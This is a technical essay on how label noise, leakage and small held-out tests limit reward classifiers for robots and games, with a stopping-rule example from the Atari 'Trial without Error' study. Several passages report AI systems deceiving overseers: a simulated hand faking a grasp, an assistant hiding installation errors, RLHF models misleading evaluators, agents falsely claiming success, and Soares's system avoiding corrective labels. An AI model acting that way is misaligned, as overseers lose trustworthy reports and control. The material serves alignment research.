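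The method needs at least three labellers. Two labellers' verdicts give only three independent numbers, which are too few to estimate the model's five unknowns (two error rates for each labeller and the share of good states). The method also assumes that labellers make mistakes independently among states of the same true class. If two labellers share a misconception and the third doesn't, the model will probably estimate low error rates for those two and high ones for the third. It likewise treats a labeller with a different but defensible standard as inaccurate. Both problems are easier to detect if the developer adds states whose true class is known from an expert or an outcome.

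### How label errors limit a test score

Suppose a model has true accuracy $a$ and the test labels have a random error rate $e$. The model's verdict matches the label if both are right or, since there are only two classes, if both are wrong. The measured accuracy is therefore

$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e .$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and a model that is right 99% of the time scores about 94.1%. The formula assumes that the model's errors and the labellers' errors are independent. If the model and the labellers tend to make the same mistakes on hard states, the score will be higher.

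A developer who knows the label noise $e$ can calculate the model's true accuracy $a$ from its measured accuracy $m$, using $a = (m-e)/(1-2e)$, but the result is sensitive to the estimate of $e$. A measured accuracy of 94.1% implies a true accuracy of 99% if the noise is 5%, but only 97.9% if it is 4%. In this example, lowering the noise estimate by one percentage point roughly doubles the model's estimated error rate.

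Labelling errors distort test results far more for a rare class than for a common one. If 10 of 1,000 frames show success and labellers mislabel 5% of all frames, they will label about 50 bad frames "good", along with 9 or 10 of the real successes. A perfect classifier would reject those 50 frames, so on the test it would appear to miss 84% of successes. Checking every frame with the rare label a second time removes most of this distortion for little extra work.

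A systematic error is worse, because it can make the better model score lower. Suppose 4% of the states show half-inserted memory cards and all the labellers wrongly call them good. A classifier that copies this mistake but is otherwise right scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 96%. A classifier that classifies every state correctly scores 96%. A developer who chooses by test score will choose the worse classifier, and a larger test set labelled by the same people would only make that choice look more certain.

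### When the labeller cannot see what matters

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known example, in which a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human evaluators were comparing short clips rather than labelling single states, but a single frame from the same camera would have been at least as misleading. A second evaluator, or anyone labelling a held-out test set from that camera, would probably have made the same mistake.

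*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically how human judgments can reward an AI for hiding problems. In its model, a person sees only an observation, forms a belief about what might have happened, and judges by the average value of those possibilities. Training on such judgments produces the policy that looks best under that belief. In one example, an AI assistant installing software can hide its error messages. When no error appears, the user can't tell whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. If the user thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, hiding the error earns more reward than showing it.

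They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best without being best must make people overestimate its results more than they would overestimate the best policy's, sacrifice real performance to make a better impression, or both. The proof concerns comparisons of whole trajectories, but the same incentive exists for state labels, because two states that look identical must get the same label on average. In small experiments, a learning algorithm that accounted for what the person couldn't see did better. But this requires knowing what the person believes, and in some cases even perfect knowledge of those beliefs doesn't determine the true reward.

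Automatic labels have the same weakness when they rely on the wrong sensor. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) simulated a two-armed robot that transferred cubes and inserted pegs, and moved the objects slightly to cause failures. An automatic check based only on readings from the robot's own body recorded 500 attempts at each task as successes, but 238 of the cube transfers and 159 of the peg insertions had failed. These rates are not estimates for real robots, since Bedi caused the failures on purpose.

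Bedi then trained one detector on the speeds of the joints and another on the object's position and size in the final camera image. The joint detector found 97% of the failed transfers but only 65% of the failed insertions, while the camera detector found 99% and 94%. The joint detector would do worse on a real robot, because sensor noise would hide the tiny differences in speed it depends on. For the peg insertions, using a different sensor clearly helped more than further analysis of the original one.

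Language agents cause a similar problem when they report success after failing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed customer-service tasks by eight language models from around the start of 2026. In 616 of the tasks (36%), the agent's last message claimed that it had done something, such as issuing a refund, that the task's records contradicted. A person who labelled the conversation without seeing those records would have little reason to doubt the claim.

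Advani used text patterns to sort failures into false claims of success and honest admissions, then had human reviewers label 200 of them before seeing the automatic labels. The human and automatic labels agreed on 91.5% of these. The paper reports a kappa of 0.86, though its counts give about 0.84. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 83.5%, with a kappa of 0.71. This is good agreement about what the agents claimed, but it doesn't measure how well people can detect failure, because a program had already established that every task had failed. The check also didn't compare two people's labels with each other, and its sample left out the fifth of failures whose last message was ambiguous.

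Advani also asked five language models to tell false successes from real ones by reading the conversations. No combination of model and prompt achieved a ROC-AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing, and giving the models the full task specification didn't help. The models tended to treat confident closing language as proof of completion. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks that weren't in its training data. By flagging 10% of conversations for human review, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best language model. It was much less accurate when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so it would need new labels for each kind of task.

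### Judging answers trained to please

Training a model to win human approval can also make its wrong answers harder to recognise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human approval. Paid evaluators then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether they came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

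Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved many more of the wrong outputs. The share of wrong outputs they approved rose from 47% to 70% in one question-answering test, and from 30% to 48% for programs. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the evaluators' tests and were also harder to read.

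The programming study also shows that agreement between people can hide shared errors. People's verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with actual correctness (0.49). If a reward model predicted these verdicts as accurately as another person did, it would still have learned many of their mistakes.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* identifies serious flaws in how that paper's models were trained. In the question-answering task, the reward models were not given the passages, and the answering model was given such short extracts that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. The critique repeated one experiment with a newer model and full passages, and the share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. It did not repeat the human study.

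The human results still show that people approved more wrong answers from these models. They are weak evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, because a model that cannot find the right answer can increase its reward only by making its answers sound right. The flaw is also another example of hidden features, since a reward model cannot distinguish true answers from false ones without the passage.

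### Whether better checks reduce these errors

These judges may all have erred because they worked under poor conditions, and a better view, more time or knowledge of the outcome might have corrected them. Better views do help, though the evidence comes from only a few tasks. OpenAI solved the grasping problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, but published no before-and-after error rates. Bedi measured how much a camera helped an automatic detector in a simulation, but did not measure the benefit for human labellers.

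There is less evidence that more time helps. The correct answers in the study by Wen and colleagues came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that careful readers can usually find the correct answer. But the study didn't test whether the evaluators would catch more of the trained model's errors if they had more time.

Checking labels against later outcomes has stronger support. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 200 people used shopping chatbots and rated the service twice, first after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs. One chatbot had been trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome.

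| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Buyers who chose to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, but the later ratings clearly showed which one was worse. This is good evidence that people can correct their judgments when they learn the outcome. It is weaker evidence about training on human labels, because a language model supplied the ratings and outcomes used to train the chatbots.

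In Advani's data, false claims made up close to half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This is consistent with the argument for outcome checks, but telecom tasks also differ from the others in other ways and included only 15 false claims.

Checking labels against outcomes works best when the label means "the goal is achieved now". For example, an operator can switch on the computer to find out whether a memory card is properly seated. If the label instead describes how likely the robot is to succeed from a state, a single outcome is weak evidence, because a robot with a 60% chance of success will often fail. Measuring that success rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 100 attempts from the same state.

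## Using a held-out test set to decide when to stop

Once the labels are accurate enough to test against, a developer can hold some back and use them to make three decisions: when to stop training the network, when to stop collecting labels, and when to let the classifier replace the person who judges the agent. Developers usually rely on a good held-out score for all three, but a score that is good enough for one decision may be almost useless for another.

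### Three decisions

A network's loss on its training states usually keeps falling during training, even after the network has begun to memorise them. The developer therefore computes the loss on a validation set after each pass through the training data. If the validation loss over five passes is 0.30, 0.18, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.19, the developer keeps the version from the third pass. This choice only requires ranking the versions, so a validation set that is somewhat too easy does little harm if it is equally easy for all of them. The best measure depends on the reward formula. If the reward is the probability itself, cross-entropy is suitable because it penalises overconfidence. If the reward is 1 above a threshold of 0.85, a better measure is the number of bad states that each version scores above 0.85.

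To decide when to stop labelling, the developer has to estimate how much the error would fall with more labels. One way is to train on a quarter of the labels, then half, then all of them, and compare the validation errors. Errors of 12%, 8% and 5% suggest that further labels will help. If the last error is 7.8% instead, more labels of the same kind probably won't help, perhaps because the model has reached the error rate of the labels.

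The curve can flatten while the classifier is still inaccurate. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (2024) describes a classifier for whether a robot had folded a sock. After training on 301 successful and 438 failed attempts, it still had a validation error of about 15%. If the curve had levelled off there, the right decision would have been to stop collecting such labels, try something else (such as a better camera angle) and keep using a human judge.

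Whether to replace the human judge depends on the classifier's actual error rate, so a test that is too easy can mislead. It also matters which errors the classifier makes. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built *AutoEval*, a system that runs robot policies day and night and counts their successes without a person watching. They train each classifier on about 1,000 labelled images, test it on roughly 100 others, and use it only if its accuracy is above 95%. Otherwise, they run it on the robot, add the images it gets wrong to the training set and train it again.

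This rule is clear, but a system with high average accuracy can still make many errors on a particular task. Zhou and colleagues tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials of each combination. Across the 1,500 trials, the automatic system counted 408 successes and human evaluators counted 379, a difference of about two percentage points. For one cloth-folding policy, the system counted 12 successes and the humans counted 3. If both counts describe the same trials, the system accepted at least 9 of 47 failures, or 19%. Failed automatic resets of the scene may explain part of the gap. The system is still very useful for comparing policies across many tasks, but a cloth-folding robot trained on those verdicts could have earned much of its reward from failures.

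### How many bad states a test needs

Suppose a classifier makes no mistakes on its test. Its true error rate could still be above zero, and the size of the test determines how far above. Let $p$ be the share of bad states that the classifier scores as good. The probability that it makes no such mistake on $n$ independent bad states is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

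$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

Any higher error rate would have produced at least one mistake in more than 95% of such tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule is accurate for $n$ above about 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can only conclude that its risk is probably below 3%.

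To show that a classifier misses fewer than 0.1% of bad states, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 held-out bad states without a single miss. If the developer allows some misses, the test has to be larger:

| Misses allowed | Bad states needed to show a miss rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

The developer has to choose a row before the test. If they start with the first row, find a miss and then extend the test to 4,700 states, the classifier gets a second chance to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

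The smallest test, which allows no misses on 3,000 bad states, is also the one a good classifier is most likely to fail. A classifier that misses 0.05% of bad states, half the allowed rate, would pass only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to miss only about 0.0017%, or about one-sixtieth of the allowed rate. If the classifier is less accurate than that, the developer needs a larger test that allows some misses to have the same chance of passing.

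The time needed to collect a test set depends mostly on how common bad states are. A robot that is still learning to insert a memory card is in a bad state nearly all the time, so 3,000 bad frames take about five minutes to record. But if only 1 state in 166 is bad, as in the Atari game Pong under the definition described below, it takes a random sample of about 498,000 states to get 3,000 bad ones. At 0.8 seconds per label, labelling them all would take 111 hours. Labelling only the states that the classifier scores as likely to be bad would be much quicker, but it would leave out the bad states that the classifier wrongly scores as good.

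Tests on real robots are often far smaller than this. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, with a classifier to judge success. For each task on the real robot, the developers recorded 80 attempts, using 50 to train the classifier, 15 to set its threshold and 15 to test it. Keeping the three sets separate is good practice, but even a perfect score on 15 attempts would be compatible with an error rate of 18%. The developers sensibly measured the final policies' success on the real robot without the classifier, so its errors couldn't inflate those results.

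Researchers who replace human annotators with language models face a similar decision, and some of their tests need far fewer labels. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a statistical procedure that uses a modest number of annotated examples to justify the replacement, but it requires the same people to annotate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, and swaps one of them for the model's label. If agreement within the mixed group is not appreciably worse than agreement among the humans, the test supports replacing a human with the model. This test often needs only about 100 items.

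A test set of 100 items can be enough to compare a model with a typical annotator on typical cases, but it is too small to measure how often the model misses something rare. If 1 state in 166 is bad, a random sample of 100 has a 55% chance of containing no bad states. A developer who needs both measurements could use the 100-item test for ordinary states and a separate, larger sample of bad states to measure misses.

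### Frames from the same attempt

All these numbers are calculated for independent cases, but frames from one video are far from independent. Splitting the data by whole attempts prevents neighbouring frames from being divided between the training and test sets. Evidence from other fields shows that this can make a large difference.

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs for sorting discarded data-centre hardware, reports that a random split would leave 75% of test images with a near-duplicate in the training set. To find near-duplicates, a program computes a 64-bit code from each image's appearance, then groups images whose codes differ in at most six bits from that of the group's central image. The developers then assign each whole group to either the training set or the test set. The same check would be useful for robot data, since two attempts that start from the same position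 can produce almost identical frames.

Leaks between training and test data affect the score by varying amounts. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) cites an experiment on repeated brain scans of the same patients, in which splitting by image instead of by patient raised the measured accuracy by eight percentage points. That would lift a classifier from 88%, which clearly fails the rule that Zhou and colleagues use, to 96%. According to a summary in *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 22 studies from 17 disciplines and found such leaks, or related ones, in at least 294 papers.

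Training on the earlier part of each video and testing on the later part can still inflate the test score. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) tested a network that separates the colours of surfaces from the light falling on them. Its quality score, in decibels where higher is better, was 17.65 with a random split of frames, 17.28 with a split in time within each scene, and 16.16 on entirely new scenes. Most of the inflation remained after the split in time because the same characters, materials and lighting persist throughout a scene. For a robot that succeeds at the end of each attempt, a split in time would also put nearly all the good states in the test set, leaving few for training.

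Leaks can also distort the choice of when to stop training. Memorising a training frame helps the network classify a near-duplicate in the validation set, so the validation loss keeps falling after the network has stopped learning anything useful. Altered copies of an image, such as cropped or brightened versions, have the same effect if they are split between the training and validation sets. Splitting the data before making the copies avoids this.

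Splitting by attempt can leave the test set with few or no examples of some kinds of state. *Local Lesion Generation is Effective for Capsule Endoscopy Image Data Augmentation* (2024) keeps all frames from one patient video together, and reports that this made the classes more unbalanced because some kinds of image appear in only some of the videos. Robot data sets often contain even fewer separate recordings. Luo and colleagues typically use 1,200 frames for a classifier, which is equivalent to about ten runs. Holding out a fifth would leave two runs for the test, and they might not include a card in the wrong slot.

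Even with a clean split, frames from one attempt count for less than the same number of separate cases. If an attempt has $m$ frames and the classifier's errors on two frames of the same attempt have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ frames are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Take 3,000 bad frames from 30 attempts of 100 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth only about 59 independent frames, so a test without a miss puts the upper bound at around 5% instead of 0.1%. More frames from the same 30 attempts would barely help.

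### Looking at the test set more than once

When a developer changes the model after seeing its test score and tests again, the new model depends partly on the test set, so its score is no longer an unbiased estimate. After enough rounds, the test set is effectively a validation set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, list "checking a stopping condition" among the common ways this happens.

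If a classifier must get at least 96 of 100 test images right to pass, one that is really 93% accurate will pass by luck 16% of the time. If the developer trained ten versions, all that accurate and with unrelated mistakes, the chance of at least one passing would be 83%. In reality the versions would share many mistakes, so the chance would be lower, but retraining until one passes always favours lucky versions.

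Dwork and colleagues show how large this effect can be, using random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An imaginary analyst kept the attributes that were correlated with the label in both sets, then combined the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, even though the analyst had used that set only to confirm which attributes to keep. A developer who uses test scores to choose between cameras, image crops and network sizes is doing something similar, though with far fewer options.

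The remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which the developer uses instead of checking the holdout set directly. When the developer asks how accurate a model is, the algorithm compares the model's accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04 plus a little random noise, the developer receives only the training accuracy. Otherwise, the developer receives the holdout accuracy with noise added, and the algorithm deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The developer therefore learns very little about the holdout set as long as the models aren't overfitting, and the noise hides the influence of any single example. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and gave a valid estimate of the accuracy.

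Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that the number of times a developer can reuse a holdout set grows roughly with the square of its size. But this growth rate is little help in judging how often a small set can be reused. Taken literally, the paper's theorem requires about 4.5 million holdout examples to guarantee answers within five percentage points for 20 questions, with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment worked with 10,000 examples. Still, a robot developer with a few hundred test frames gains little from the guarantee and will usually find it easier to record new frames.

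There is a simpler method when the developer only needs to know whether the classifier passes. Suppose that the developer decides in advance to test at most 20 versions, learns only "pass" or "fail" each time, and stops at the first pass. Before any given test, the only thing the developer knows about the test set is that all the previous versions failed. The chance that any unacceptable version passes is then at most the sum of the chances for the 20 tests. To keep the total at 5%, each test has to be strict enough that an unacceptable version passes only 0.25% of the time. For a test without misses, this replaces $3/n$ with

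$$\frac{\ln(20/0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{6}{n} .$$

Twenty tests therefore require only twice as many bad states, 6,000 instead of 3,000. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general result for tests that return a single bit.

The method fails as soon as the developer looks at which test states the classifier got wrong, because those states then become training material and the next test needs new ones. Studying errors is often the best way to improve a classifier, and developers can do this as much as they like with the validation set.

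### A classifier takes over from a person in three Atari games

The clearest case of stopping on a held-out score is an experiment in which the human judge actually stopped supervising. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train an agent to play a video game without ever making a mistake that a person considered catastrophic. A person watches the slowed-down game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person blocks it, a safe action replaces it, and the agent receives a penalty. The system records every state and proposed action, with a binary label for whether the person blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker then learns to predict these labels.

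These labels apply to a state and an action together, unlike binary state labels. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle down can be catastrophic in a state where moving it up is safe. Deciding when to stop is still the same problem, and a catastrophic action that the classifier lets through corresponds to a missed bad state.

According to the paper, the person keeps watching until the classifier "performs well on a held-out subset of the training data". The classifier then takes over permanently, both blocking actions and giving penalties. The paper gives no numerical pass mark, but it describes how to choose the classifier's threshold. The threshold starts very low, so that the classifier blocks almost anything doubtful, and rises until the agent is free enough to learn the game.

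Saunders and colleagues chose a different catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. A single well-timed action can prevent each of these mistakes, so the person watching needs no skill at the game. Two of the researchers watched for about 4.5 hours. The classifier then supervised the agent at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

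In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the agent played well and caused no catastrophes, while agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 in each game. The *Pong* classifier also worked, without any new labels, for agents with other designs, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

This is a strong result for so little labelling, but the held-out score can't have been the main reason to expect it. The Pong data contained only about 120 catastrophes. If a fifth of them had been held out and the classifier had caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would still have been about 12%. The classifier succeeded because the rule it had to learn was extremely simple, and the evidence for its reliability comes mostly from how it performed after the person left.

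Blocking also mattered more than the penalty. For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that they penalized for catastrophes but did not block after the start of training. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot. After a long time without a catastrophe, its network changed until it tried one again. A classifier used only as a reward would have had the same limitation, however accurate it was.

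### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}} ,$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one state and action, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs in its training data, and $\rho$ (here a ratio, not a correlation) is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, so the total was $0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 15{,}900$ seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

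The ratio was this low because a beginner at Pong keeps trying to enter the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid it, and only 1 observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. If the person had started with an agent like that, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous work. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent may need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

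The formula covers only the training data. Proving a miss rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 catastrophes, compared with 120 for training, so the test would take 25 times as much work. That is the 111 hours calculated above for a beginner at Pong, and more than seven years of continuous labelling for an agent that has learned to avoid the zone. No laboratory will label states for seven years, so developers need a more efficient way to find or create rare bad states.

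In *Space Invaders*, for example, the agent started on the left of the screen, and once the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beyond that barrier, where it received no penalties. Collecting examples for the other two barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so Saunders and colleagues started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. A developer can build a test set the same way, but it gives less certainty because it measures errors on the situations the developer thought of, in proportions the developer chose.

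### Twenty minutes of correcting labels

The method was only partly successful in *Road Runner*. Later in training, the agent reached states that the first classifier misjudged. The average death rate was 0.002 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent without supervision. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the classifier's 20,000 training frames. Retraining the classifier on the corrected labels reduced the death rate to 0.0001 per frame.

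They watched whole episodes and looked for individual frames where the classifier disagreed with the label. They couldn't have examined every frame in that time, since that would have meant checking about 17 per second. Looking for disagreements is an efficient way to find random labeling mistakes, because a classifier trained on thousands of mostly correct labels will often disagree with the wrong ones. It is less useful for finding systematic errors, which the classifier learns to copy.

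The improvement took only 20 minutes of correcting labels, rather than hours of extra labelling, although part of it may have been chance, because an agent explores differently each time it trains. A held-out subset of the original labels would have contained the same kinds of mistakes. It therefore makes sense to check the existing labels before deciding that a classifier needs more, and to check the test labels most carefully.

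The improved classifier still fell short of the goal of losing no lives. At 0.0001 deaths per frame, the agent loses 100 lives per million frames. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that handing over completely to the classifier might be impossible in many domains. If an agent meets some situations only late in training, a person has to watch the whole time, or the system has to detect new situations and call the person back.

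### Writing down a pass mark

"Performs well" is too vague to serve as a stopping criterion, because a developer who wants to move on can always decide that the score is good enough. "Above 95% on 100 images" is much better, but it doesn't limit false positives separately or say how often the developer may try again. For the memory card robot, a fuller version might read:

The classifier replaces the operator if, in 60 new failed attempts, it never scores a state above 0.85, and if it recognises at least 45 of 50 new successes within a second. The attempts come from the robot's own practice, on at least three days. Two people label them without seeing the scores, and we keep the states they are unsure about in the test. We will run this test once. If the classifier fails, we will keep the operator, add the 110 attempts to the training data, and use new attempts for the next test.

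The limits in this example apply to whole attempts because a single false positive is enough to end a failed attempt with an undeserved reward. If the classifier gives no false positives in 60 failed attempts, we can be 95% confident that it gives them in fewer than 5% of failed attempts. Sixty attempts are also much closer to independent than 60 frames. At ten seconds each, they take ten minutes of robot time, whereas showing that the classifier meets the equivalent limit for single frames, about 0.05%, would take nearly 6,000 independent bad frames. The second limit, on missed successes, is looser because the robot can still learn if the classifier occasionally misses one. Recognising 45 of 50 successes shows only that the classifier misses fewer than about 20% of them.

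The pass mark should depend on how the classifier will be used. A classifier that only ranks finished policies could pass with more false positives, provided they were equally common for every policy. One that guards against injuries would need a far stricter limit, and if bad states are too rare to test it, the pass mark should require human oversight to continue.

Whoever sets a pass mark should also decide when to repeat the test. Reasons to repeat it include a new camera, a different type of card, a change in lighting, or a large change in how the robot behaves. Zhou and colleagues rechecked their classifiers after two months and roughly 200 hours of operation, and the accuracy was 96%, just above their limit.

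## Whether the model generalises to unfamiliar states

The memory card robot's test used new attempts, but they all came from one robot, one workspace and one kind of card. A classifier that passes should work on more attempts like these. Several rules can fit the same labels equally well, and the classifier might also work with a new camera, another robot or a blue card, depending on which rule it learned.

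### Rules that fit the same labels

Suppose the gripper is open in every labelled picture of a cup on the shelf, because the robot has just let go, and closed in every other picture. A classifier could learn "the cup is on the shelf" or "the gripper is open". Both rules fit all the training labels, and both would score 100% on a held-out test set of any size from the same recordings. They give different answers only on pictures that the recordings lack, such as an open gripper above an empty shelf.

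The link between two features is rarely perfect. If the gripper is open without a cup on the shelf in 1 state out of 1,000, a test of 500 independent states has a 61% chance of including no such state. A classifier that relies on the gripper would be right on 99.9% of states drawn the same way. If a robot in training then opened its gripper too early in 30% of states, the classifier would be wrong about all of those states.

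More generally, let $e$ be the error rate on the kinds of state that the test contains, and let $u$ be the share of states in later use that belong to other kinds. If the familiar kinds keep their proportions, the error rate in use lies between

$$(1-u)\,e \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)\,e + u .$$

With $e = 1\%$ and $u = 10\%$, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. More test states from the same recordings would give a better estimate of $e$, but they can't narrow this range because they include none of the unfamiliar states.

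A developer who suspects that the model is judging success by whether the gripper is open can record the missing combinations: an open gripper with no cup on the shelf, and a closed gripper touching a cup that is already in place. The deliberate near misses in HIL-SERL serve this purpose. But this only works for correlations that somebody has thought of.

### Labels of happy people

Soares applies this problem to much more capable systems. He assumes that nobody can write a formula for what people value, just as nobody can write one for recognising a cat, so a system would have to learn values from labelled examples. It would rate possible outcomes and take the action that leads to the highest-rated one.

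The next premise is that examples contain little information about anything that rarely varies. Soares imagines describing outcomes by three quantities: how many human-shaped objects seem happy, how big they are, and how much they matter morally. In almost all human experience, objects that look human and happy are people, roughly two metres tall, who matter morally. Labels collected from that experience therefore contain almost no information about how to rate human-shaped objects that are tiny or don't matter morally.

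A system that maximises the number of happy-looking objects would then push the other two quantities to extremes, because the easiest way to raise the number is to build small machines that need few resources. He objects to Hibbard's recogniser of happy faces for this reason. He also argues that adding restrictions would not repair the goal, because the system would still maximise the count by whatever means remained. If the designers required real humans, the system could drug them, and if the designers banned drugs, it could stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

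Labelled outcomes can have the same gap as Hibbard's faces. If every happy person gets a high rating and every suffering person a low one, "people are happy" fits the labels, but so does "human-shaped things say that they are happy". A single smiling machine with a low rating would distinguish the two interpretations. Soares thinks a developer could easily leave out that example because it seems too obvious to need a label.

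Soares is right to warn that the labels alone do not determine the rule, but he does not show that a system would learn the wrong one. That depends on which rule is easier for the system to learn, and he says only that the simplest generalisation *may* be the one about appearances.

Soares's proposed remedy is *ambiguity identification*, in which the system identifies dimensions on which its labels give little information and asks about them. But there are countless such dimensions, and most don't matter. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and asks whether brains matter only long after the programmers have lost interest. A system that already rates smiling machines highly might also have a reason to avoid new labels, if it predicts that they would lead it to produce fewer smiling machines.

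### When the world model changes

Even complete and unambiguous labels can stop working when the system's model of the world changes. Suppose programmers want a system to make diamond. They label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the system's model. The system later develops a better theory of physics, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in the new model, so every outcome gets the same label. The system's choices then depend entirely on the small probability it still assigns to atoms being fundamental.

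Soares calls this *ontology identification*, the problem of finding what a label refers to after the system's description of the world has changed. A robot classifier can have a mild version of this problem. Johannsmeier and Narang train a small network on the outputs of a frozen image network. If somebody replaced the image network with a better one, the small network would apply its old weights to outputs that now mean something else, and its scores would be worthless.

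This is easy to repair because the developer still has the labelled pictures and can retrain the small network on them. Soares suggests that advanced systems could similarly reinterpret their original training data whenever their world model improves, but thinks this needs new ideas before anyone can use it. The robot case is easier because both networks take the same pictures as input, so nobody has to work out what the labels refer to.

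### The tank story is a legend

The story of a tank classifier that passed on withheld photographs but failed on new ones, because it had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks, is almost certainly untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces versions of the story over several decades and finds no first-hand source. The versions differ on whether it happened in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, whose tanks they were, and whether the classifier relied on clouds, shadows, trees or differences in how the film was developed.

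Most citations of the tank story trace back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who call the story a "legend". The details differ even among papers that cite this article. The Dreyfuses say the tanks were photographed on a sunny day, while Soares says the day was cloudy. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, cites the article for a network that distinguished Soviet tanks from American ones.

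The story probably began with a question from the audience. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk about 50 years earlier on a network that detected tanks, where he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have established whether he was right. The real project that best fits the story processed its photographs in a way that removes differences in overall brightness.

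Other cases are better documented. Torralba and Efros found in 2011 that when a classifier trained to recognise cars in one photo collection was tested on another, its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%. A later study found that an older type of classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark, while a neural network trained for the same task relied on the horse itself. Taylor and colleagues report that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich recalled his laboratory preparing microscope slides of different bugs on different days. The classifier told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

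*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that a modern network would be unlikely to fail as completely as the one in the story, because developers routinely vary the brightness of training pictures and start from networks already trained on huge, varied collections. The argument is convincing for brightness, and the measured cases suggest that a classifier usually keeps part of its accuracy on new data. But a reward classifier can do serious damage even if its accuracy stays above chance. A drop of 20 percentage points would be enough if most of the additional errors were false positives.

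### Whether language models already know what people value

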